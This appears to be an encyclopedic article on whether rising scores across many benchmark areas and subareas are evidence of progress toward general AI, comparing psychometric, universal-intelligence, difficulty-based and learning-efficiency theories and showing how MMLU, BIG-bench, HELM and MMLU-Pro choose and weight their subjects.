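# Breadth and fine-grained competence as evidence of progress toward general artificial intelligence

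## What breadth, fine-grained competence and general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general rather than specialised ability. An AGI would cope with most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Many competing definitions have appeared since then. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that the concept nevertheless implicitly assumes that advanced AI will be highly capable across a broad set of tasks, as people are.

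Nobody can observe generality directly, so developers and researchers test AI systems on more and more subjects, skills, languages and occupations, and often interpret rising scores across them as progress toward AGI. The 2026 thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* opens with the complaint that researchers often report test results as if they were general capabilities. Whether rising scores are good evidence of progress toward AGI depends on what the tests contain, how a system achieved its scores, and how one defines general intelligence.

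### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems can take the same test. One item in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, describes a family with 180 children and a ratio of boys to girls of 5 to 7, and asks how much each boy gets if the boys share $3,900. There are 75 boys, so the answer is $52. In each of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the system must pick the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene. A battery is a set of tests given together to cover many abilities. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) uses the term for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used collection of subject tests.

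Breadth is how many areas a system is competent in, and depth is how well it performs within one area. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these versatility and proficiency.

Areas divide into subareas, as science divides into organic chemistry, optics and others. A system has fine-grained competence when it does well in each subarea, not just on average across them. A subgroup can be a set of items whose results testers report separately, whichever subarea they come from, such as all the questions that include a diagram. It can also be a set of the people a system serves, such as the speakers of one language, and scores can differ between languages even when the questions are the same. A system's profile is the set of its separate scores on each ability or area.

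### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems take a test battery that covers six areas, with the same number of items in each. The figures are invented percentages of correct answers.

| Area | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| History | 60 | 95 |
| Law | 60 | 95 |
| Science | 60 | 95 |
| Reading diagrams | 60 | 40 |
| Planning a long task | 60 | 25 |
| Learning a new rule | 60 | 10 |
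| Average | 60 | 60 |

Systems A and B have the same total score. If 50% counts as competent, A is competent in six areas and B in three. If the bar is 80%, A is competent in none and B still in three. So breadth can't be measured until someone sets a standard of depth, and changing that standard can change which system is broader.

The total is an equally poor guide to which system to use. Someone with a legal question should take it to B. But suppose a job needs one correct step from each of the six areas, and success at each step is independent of the others. A would finish it about 4.7% of the time (0.6 to the sixth power) and B about 0.9%, so A is the better choice even though both usually fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of uneven AI performance, argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability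 varies from task to task and users cannot tell where it is reliable.

A rise in the average also hides where a system improved. If B's average rises by five points, B could have gone from 10% to 40% at learning new rules and stayed the same elsewhere. For A, the same rise could come from a small gain in every area or a 30-point gain in one. These are different kinds of progress, but the new average is 65 in every case.

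Publishing a system's scores in all six areas helps, but each area's score can still hide differences among its subareas. B's 95% in science could be the average of ten equal subareas, nine at 100% and organic chemistry at 50%. A's scores are even across the six areas, but its 60% in science could be the average of five equal subareas at 100%, 100%, 60%, 30% and 10%. Testers can't keep splitting areas indefinitely, because each split leaves fewer test items behind each score. With 1,000 items, a score of 60% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 1.5 points; with 20 items, it is about 11. Morris and colleagues face a similar trade-off in choosing how many categories to report, because too few can conceal important strengths and weaknesses and too many make the profile unwieldy.

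It is tempting to call B jagged and A smooth. The word has a short history: O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, connects the researcher Andrej Karpathy's "jagged intelligence" of 2024 to a 2023 paper, co-written by Ethan Mollick, about a "jagged technological frontier". In the sense that matters for comparisons with general intelligence, though, raw percentages do not settle who is jagged. People are uneven too. Morris and colleagues therefore define jaggedness as departure from the human pattern, and they measure it in two steps. For each task they compute

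z = (system's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation,

and cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of these z values across tasks. A system that beats people by the same margin everywhere has a J of 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin everywhere.

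If people average 90, 90, 90, 35, 20 and 5 on the six areas, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each, then the invented system B is half a standard deviation above people in every area and its J is 0. System A has the same score in every area, but its J is about 2.9, so it is the more jagged of the two relative to people.

Morris and colleagues give a worked example with Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for a J of 1.50. They offer the calculation as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more. The result also depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts. Against ordinary adults, the model would probably have reached the cap of 3, and J would have been near 2.

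### What psychologists found in people

The idea that many test scores might reveal one general ability comes from research on people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on different kinds of mental tests too. Later studies have found the same pattern across many test batteries and populations, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated scores, then yields a general factor, known as *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in performance. This factor measures people relative to one another and does not explain why the correlations exist. McGrew (2023), in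 *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical factor, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified mechanism in the brain that would produce it.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the usual account of how abilities are organised below *g*. It has three levels, with general ability at the top, then broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge, working memory and processing speed, and then narrow abilities within each broad one. Fluid reasoning, for instance, includes induction and quantitative reasoning. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while Ilić and Gignac use a version with about 16 broad abilities. According to McGrew, the test author Richard Woodcock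 brokered the CHC label in 1999 for practical convenience, and John Horn and John Carroll continued to disagree about the top level even though they shared the label. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it could be a mathematical artefact. Several groups have since used all or part of the theory to score AI systems.

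### From breadth to generality: four premises

A high score on a battery is in the first place a fact about that battery. It takes an argument to get from there to general intelligence. Test designers discuss such arguments under the heading of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers claim it measures. On the account that Samuel Messick put forward in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity concerns the evidence and assumptions that link a score to its interpretation, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains. For the step from breadth to generality, the assumptions are these:

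1. The battery samples the domain fairly.
2. The scores reflect ability and not preparation for the test.
3. The abilities tested are those that general intelligence consists of.
4. Competence in the tested areas carries over to untested ones.

Unfair sampling can change a result without any change in the systems. If history, law and science supplied four fifths of the items instead of half, B would score 81% and A would still score 60%. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the battery's contents with an independent inventory of the domain. Morris and colleagues mention two such inventories for occupational skills, the American O*NET, with 232 work activities, and the European ESCO, with about 14,000 skills. Burnell and colleagues made a similar comparison for cognition and found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's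 knowledge and control of its own thinking). Breakdowns by subarea and subgroup also help, because they show which parts of the domain are covered by only a handful of items, or none.

A student who has seen the exam paper can get full marks and know very little. The counterpart in AI is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. A laboratory can also prepare a system for a benchmark without contamination, by training it on many problems of the same type. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that laboratories optimise against known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that he considers absent from psychological testing. The useful evidence about preparation comes from tests on private or newly written items, from searches of the training data, and from experiments that vary the preparation and measure how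 far the score moves. A breakdown of scores by subject helps little, because a system that had prepared for every part of a public test battery would still show fine-grained competence.

Whether the tests cover the right abilities depends partly on theory, and theories differ. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, capture what a highly general and highly capable system needs. Krakauer objects to the usual use of "general intelligence", because in psychology the term describes correlations between abilities and not simply the number of abilities. Ilić and Gignac add that the general factor appears in people at all levels of ability, so in this sense a low scorer's intelligence is no less general than a high scorer's. Someone who uses the term this way will look for correlations between abilities across many AI systems,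 and will not count one system's competence in an extra subject as extra generality.

A second part of this premise is the empirical claim that a test of memory, for example, measures memory. Burnell and colleagues observe that if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search. Studies of how each test relates to other tests can expose such mismatches, and there is reason to look for them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that almost all had weaknesses in their definition of the phenomenon, their tasks, their metrics or their claims.

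Generality is worth having because it carries over to areas nobody tested. No test battery can include every task, so a claim of generality always goes beyond the data. In people, the positive manifold partly justifies this inference, but how much depends on its cause. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the theory that *g* is a real ability used in many tasks, so its benefits should transfer across them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out a rival account, in which two tests correlate because they share some basic processes. Skill should then carry over only as far as tasks share those processes. A third explanation is mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another during development. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* found support for it in a cohort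 of 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning later gained more in vocabulary.

An AI system has a different history from any of these people, so we need separate evidence that its abilities carry over to other tasks. Direct evidence comes from using its scores to predict its performance on tasks that weren't used to produce them, then checking the predictions. Transfer experiments and records of real work test the same premise. One reason for caution is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, cited in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that looked similar.

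Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They make a weaker claim about a system that beats the median person in all ten, saying only that it is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. They add that the links between the faculties and practical performance still need empirical study.

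## What theories of intelligence count as evidence of generality

Theories of intelligence define generality differently, so two people can agree on all of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it has become more general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several kinds of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance, not under those based on human psychometrics or the efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the result needs an independent check, but the theories do conflict as the result suggests.

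### Success in all possible environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a chess opponent or a game of guessing coin tosses. The environment also sends the agent rewards, which can add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

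Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of description, so success in an environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as equal success in 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that expect 10 to do better on average.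 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition.

Under these weights, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, picks the most promising one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That agent would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

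By the same reasoning, a language model that improves in organic chemistry, tax law and forty other subjects gains very little universal intelligence from those subjects themselves, because each takes a very long program to describe. The gain is large only if whatever improved the model also improves its performance in many simple environments it has never encountered.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large random sample of programs and replacing K with a measure that also takes running time into account. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) pursued this approach and warned that a practical test would not be straightforward to build. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language used to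 measure program length. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. The theory clearly defines what would be evidence of generality, but it offers almost no way to use the subject scores that laboratories publish.

### Performance on the tasks people do

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind first released in 2023, stays much closer to ordinary benchmarks. It rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance has six levels, from No AI to Superhuman. Above the lowest levels, the standard is a percentile of skilled adults, such as the 50th for Competent and the 99th for Virtuoso. Generality has two values, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Burnell and colleagues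 present their own list of faculties as a continuation of this paper.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the ratings, in which Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are Virtuoso Narrow AI and Virtuoso AGI is "not yet achieved". Aguilera Briones reports that the leading language models were at the first level, Emerging AGI, and that no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. These ratings cover systems only up to 2023.

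On this view, improvement in many subareas is direct evidence of progress, but it matters which subareas improve. Competent AGI requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system at the 95th percentile in law and the 20th in planning would get closer to that by rising to the 55th in planning, but not by rising to the 99th in law.

A scale that classes systems only as narrow or general can't show a system gradually becoming more general. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise this binary division and propose five levels of generality instead. A five-level scale can show a system's competence widening before it reaches the top level. The evidence is still the range of tasks a system can handle, though, so someone has to decide how to count tasks. Organic chemistry could count as one task or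 fifty, and that choice affects how much a system has broadened by learning all of it.

### How performance falls with difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) judge generality by how an agent's successes and failures depend on task difficulty, rather than by counting the areas it covers. Because an agent with limited resources must fail at some tasks, they call it fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, and fails only beyond that. A simple assistant that can do every easy task is therefore general but not very capable.

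To measure this, they plot the share of tasks that the agent gets right, ψ(h), against difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. For generality they first compute a quantity M by adding up h × ψ(h) over all difficulties, which gives more weight to successes on hard tasks. Then

spread = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1 ÷ spread.

If the curve stays at 100% and then drops straight to zero, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Here are three invented systems, tested on tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

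| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Q | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| R | None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three get half of the tasks right. On the normalised version of the measure, which runs from −1 to 1, they score 1, 0 and −1.

Now suppose that P also learns all the hard tasks in one of five equally large subareas. Its capability rises to 6, but its generality falls from infinity to 0.5 because it now solves hard problems in one subarea while failing easier ones in the others. Suppose Q's weakness is instead that it knows everything about one subarea and nothing about a second of the same size. If Q learns the easy half of the second, its capability rises from 5 to 7.5 and its generality doubles to 0.4. So a gain in a subarea can count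 for or against generality on this theory, depending on whether the system learns easy tasks that it used to fail.

The measure can pick out specialists without labels for the subareas. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to continue or complete series of letters. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic progressions, scored very well but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and missed simple ones that followed other patterns. In an image-recognition comparison, people and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the easiest items, but none of the six neural networks did.

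A system's generality score depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. For letter series, the researchers used a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, and for rats in a smell-memory test, they used the number of smells to remember. Neither measure can show whether a given contract-law question is harder than a given geometry problem. One can instead call an item difficult if most other systems fail it, but then a system's generality depends on which other systems took the test, which the researchers wanted to avoid. They leave a universal measure of difficulty to future work. Until one exists, generality scores for tests that cover many school and professional subjects will be hard to interpret.

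### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly restates this as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so.

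Suppose two systems each reach 80% in ten new subareas, but one needed 100,000 worked examples in each subarea and the other needed 50. Their profiles are identical, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent if both started with the same priors and the tasks were equally new to them. Chollet controls for priors and experience because unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill at any number of tasks with little or no ability to generalise. A rise across forty subareas is therefore weak evidence of generality unless the priors and experience behind it are known. The evidence is stronger if each new subarea requires less training than the last. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this idea by using puzzles whose rules the test-taker has to work out from a few examples.

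*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* also concludes that a more intelligent system is a more general one, because efficient learning opens up a wider range of skills. On this view, generality is a matter of degree. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is more cautious. It expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

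Legg and Hutter had already argued against including computational efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They observe that we wouldn't think a rat more intelligent than a person just because it learned and solved problems equally well with a smaller brain. Their measure, universal intelligence, does reward an agent for learning quickly from experience. They disagree with Chollet about built-in knowledge, because they count an agent's success whatever its source, while he discounts whatever knowledge its makers built in.

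### Correlations across systems

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who proposed definitions of human and artificial intelligence in 2024, equate general intelligence with the positive manifold (the positive correlations among scores on different cognitive tests), whatever the level of ability. The counterpart in machines would be shared variation in the performance of many AI systems, so a single system does not become more general by adding forty subareas.

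If history scores across a hundred models correlate strongly with scores in law, chemistry and planning, that is evidence of generality even if all the models perform poorly. Correlations require scores to vary between models, so a set of tests can't provide this kind of evidence once every model scores 100% on everything, however impressive the models are.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that a general factor describes a population and not its members. A population can have a strong factor even if a few individuals are very specialised, or a weak one even if some are very general. When they gave 496 people a set of maze puzzles, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation, yet some of the people were highly general on their measure. Populations of AI systems are also easy to manipulate, since anyone can change the correlations by adding a hundred copies of the same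 odd program. This doesn't refute Gignac and Szodorai, who are describing a different property, but a buyer or a regulator can't use their theory to determine whether one particular system is general.

### A table of answers and a thousand specialists

Two unusual systems could both score excellently in every subarea of a broad battery of tests. One looks up each question in a vast table of stored answers. The other is a router, a program that passes each question to one of a thousand narrow specialists and returns the specialist's answer. The six theories would classify these systems as follows.

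| Theory | Is the table general? | Is the router general? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Only if it covers nearly every possible course of events | Only if the specialists also cope with simple unfamiliar environments |
| *Levels of AGI* | On the tasks it covers, but it can't learn new skills | Yes, if its range is wide and includes learning new skills |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | To the degree that its range is wide | To the degree that its range is wide |
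| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Yes, if it has no gaps up to some difficulty | Yes, if the specialists leave no gaps up to some difficulty |
| Chollet | No | No, unless it makes new skills cheap to learn |
| Gignac and Szodorai | The question needs a population of systems | The question needs a population of systems |

The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test, in which it must hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's, without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care, because a table that succeeds in a huge variety of environments has the ability they set out to define. They could hardly answer otherwise, since in their formalism an agent is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A complete table and a clever program that always behave alike are therefore formally the same agent.

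A complete table would be too large to build, though. It would need an entry for every history, not just every question, because even one of Legg and Hutter's simplest environments rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. Single questions alone would require too many entries. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters, while the observable universe has something like 10^80 atoms. Any table that someone could build would cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have very low universal intelligence.

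A realistic case is a system that has memorised part of a test. Suppose it knows 40% of the answers, scattered at random, and can do nothing else. It will get about 40% right at every level of difficulty, which gives it a normalised generality of 0 on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. A system with real ability would usually do better on the easy items. If a system has memorised the whole test, it gets everything right, and the measure can't detect the memorisation.

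*Levels of AGI* judges what a system can do, not how it does it, so its only objection to the lookup table is that looking things up is not learning. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), *Levels of AGI* allows that research into the inner workings of AI systems might one day make process-based definitions usable. Chollet can reject the table without such research, because everything it can do was in it from the start. He would give no credit even to a table of histories that imitated a fast learner, since its apparent learning would all have been built in as priors.

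The table also shows that a positive manifold, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, need not be evidence of general intelligence. If a hundred tables of different sizes were tested, the bigger ones would do better on every test, all the scores would correlate, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflected only size. Gignac and Szodorai can answer this objection because they define intelligence in terms of success at novel goals. Every table would fail at truly novel tasks, so the correlations would disappear. They classify much of what current systems show as achievement or expertise.

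Legg and Hutter describe something close to the router when they discuss giving machines human intelligence tests. These tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of algorithms for common test questions. A computer could have one routine for shapes, one for number sequences and one for verbal analogies, and it might get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, even a thousand such routines could add little to a machine's measured intelligence. If each routine masters one environment with a 100-bit description, the thousand environments together weigh slightly less than a single environment with a 90-bit description.

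The router does better on the measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, as long as the specialists between them solve every task up to the same difficulty. But the measure is sensitive to routing mistakes. If the specialists can solve everything up to difficulty 5 but the router sends a random 10% of questions to the wrong specialist, which then fails, generality falls from infinity to 0.67. Chollet would test how the router handles a 1,001st speciality. If engineers have to build another specialist with the usual amount of work, the router is no more intelligent than it was with ten. If it can combine its existing specialists and learn the new skill from a few examples, that ability is its intelligence.

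In a population of routers, the correlations would depend on how companies built them. If every company built its own specialists, and the quality of its law specialist did not predict the quality of its chemistry specialist, there would be no positive manifold. If the companies all used the same specialists and differed only in how accurately they routed questions, scores would be positively correlated across subjects.

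Some current models already use something like the router. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that these models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and attribute the models' best performance to this internal specialisation. However, the parts of such a model are trained together and can share what they learn, whereas the thousand specialists in the example share nothing.

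Knowing how a system works helps to predict what it will do on tasks that nobody has tried, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to look inside it. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* starts from Block's objection and reports experiments in which people saw an agent's algorithm and a single example of its behaviour, so they had to use the algorithm to estimate how well the agent would do elsewhere. A person who learned that an agent was a lookup table would have good reason to estimate low. In practice, one can also detect a lookup table or a collection of specialists from the outside, by giving it a kind of task for which nobody has stored an answer or built a specialist.

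### The argument that nothing is truly general

Some researchers think the whole search for generality is a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose co-authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make the case at length. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A truly general system could do, or learn to do, any task whatever.
2. No single method works best on every problem, and a system with finite resources that divides them among endlessly many tasks has next to nothing for each.
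3. So no finite system is truly general.
4. People are finite too, and evolution has specialised them for the tasks that mattered to their survival.
5. So people are not general either, and a definition of AGI that takes human ability as its model of generality contradicts itself.

The claim about methods rests on the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). For example, a machine sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. One method always repeats the second digit, and another always predicts the opposite digit. Each method is right on four of the eight possible strings. No method can do better on average if all eight strings are equally likely, but repeating is the better method if strings such as 000 and 111 are more common than the rest.

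The no-free-lunch theorem depends on giving all problems equal weight. Legg and Hutter argue that it doesn't make universal intelligence impossible, because they weight problems unequally. They add that a different theorem might still limit what computable agents can achieve, but they know of none. Our world also has many regularities, and a method that exploits them can do well on many real problems without doing well on all conceivable ones.

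Tasks can often share resources, although the argument from finite resources assumes that each task needs its own. Someone who learns to read can use the skill in history, law and chemistry without relearning it for each subject. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and do harm when they compete for the same capacity. How many tasks one system can do well is therefore an empirical question, and the answer will depend on the tasks. Their example of a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry is persuasive because those tasks have so little in common.

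They offer several kinds of evidence for human specialisation. People find walking easy and chess hard, and for computers it is the other way round. Bats and some other animals can navigate by echolocation. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary modern program. But the Carlsen example mostly shows a limit on how good a person can get in one area, and is very little evidence of how many areas a person can learn. Echolocation is better evidence for their conclusion, because it is a whole kind of task that people can't do well.

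Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk responded that the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their case is stronger, because an ability that would take unlimited resources to use is a poor basis for calling an actual person or machine general.

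A more effective reply is to reject the first step, because a system can be general relative to a particular scope. Chollet ties intelligence to a scope of application, so he wants to compare general AI with human intelligence, which he describes as general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but "general" can be relative in the same way as "tall". A tall child is short beside most adults, and the word is still useful because everyone knows the comparison is with other children. Similarly, a system can be general over desk work, or over everything an educated adult can learn in a year, and be useless at echolocation.

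Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal, like others, needs a stated range of tasks. They propose to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by the speed of learning. They limit the tasks outside the human range to those with utility, to exclude an infinity of pointless ones, but acknowledge that they haven't defined utility precisely. Defining it would amount to listing the tasks that matter.

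Part of their argument survives: anyone who calls a system general should say which tasks the claim covers. Generality over the range of human tasks may be a good target, since those are the tasks that people want done. But it is no reason to expect success outside that range, where people themselves might do badly. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain deals with information from human senses.

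## Broad benchmarks and how their scores are broken down

People who build a broad benchmark choose its subjects, find questions for each subject and decide how much each subject counts toward the total score. Different choices can make the same progress look broad or narrow.

### How the first broad benchmarks chose their areas

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU after language models had matched people on two earlier collections of language tests, each within about a year of its release. Models learn from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but the older tests covered very little of what they might have learned from these sources. MMLU therefore covers 57 subjects that people study, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from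 free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

The choice of MMLU's subjects depended partly on which questions were freely available and was not based on a theory of knowledge. Some subjects overlap. Mathematics, for example, is tested at elementary, high-school and college level, and abstract algebra is a separate subject. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) later merged the 57 subjects into 14 disciplines, so a system that does well on all of MMLU can be described as competent in either 57 areas or 14.

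MMLU's total score is the share of all questions a system gets right, so subjects with more questions have more weight. Wang and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 145 engineering questions among MMLU's 13,937. A ten-point improvement in law raises the total by about 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for engineering. If all 57 subjects had equal weight, the gains would be about 0.5 points for law, which covers three subjects, and 0.2 for engineering.

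OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that it had unusual breadth but had not mastered any subject. They also noticed that it did better at college mathematics (35.0%) than at elementary mathematics (29.9%). Failing easy tasks while passing harder ones would count against generality on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. However, the college test has only 100 questions, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point lead.

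*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks chosen and submitted by about 450 volunteers from 132 institutions. The tasks include finding checkmate in one move and matching stories to proverbs. The organisers rescaled each task's score so that 0 meant poor performance and 100 meant very good performance, then averaged the tasks with equal weight. A task with a few dozen items could therefore affect the average as much as one with thousands. The range of tasks is very wide, but it reflects what AI researchers found interesting rather than a sample from an inventory of what people do.

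Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford took a more systematic approach in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022). They first classified possible uses by task, type of text and language, then chose 16 core scenarios from that classification, mostly using existing datasets. Starting with the classification let them see and list what they had left out. Besides accuracy, they measured qualities such as robustness to small changes in wording and fairness across groups.

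HELM ranked models on a given quality by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, but it ignores the size of each win. Suppose a model beats every rival by half a point in 15 scenarios and trails them all by 40 points in a sixteenth. Its win rate is 94% despite this serious gap. Adding a new model to the comparison can also lower a model's win rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

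### MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and over a year later most leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the test was the problem, because it mostly measured knowledge, had only three wrong options per question and contained errors. To make MMLU-Pro, they gave the old questions to eight small models and dropped the 5,886 that more than four answered correctly. They added new questions, mainly in science and engineering, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. Experts then checked the answers, and the finished benchmark has 12,032 questions.

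These changes also altered what the total score measures. The filter removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, and most of the additions were technical. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up about 15% of MMLU and 39% of MMLU-Pro. A model that improves only in those four subjects will appear to have progressed much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

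GPT-4o had the highest MMLU-Pro score in Wang and colleagues' mid-2024 results, at 72.6%. By the end of 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported scores of around 90% for the leading models, so MMLU-Pro now separates the best models little better than MMLU did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may not capture depth of comprehension or creative responses as well as open-ended questions do. The test also has no images or sound. A perfect score would not show that a system could do the work described in the questions, such as writing a legal brief or designing a bridge.

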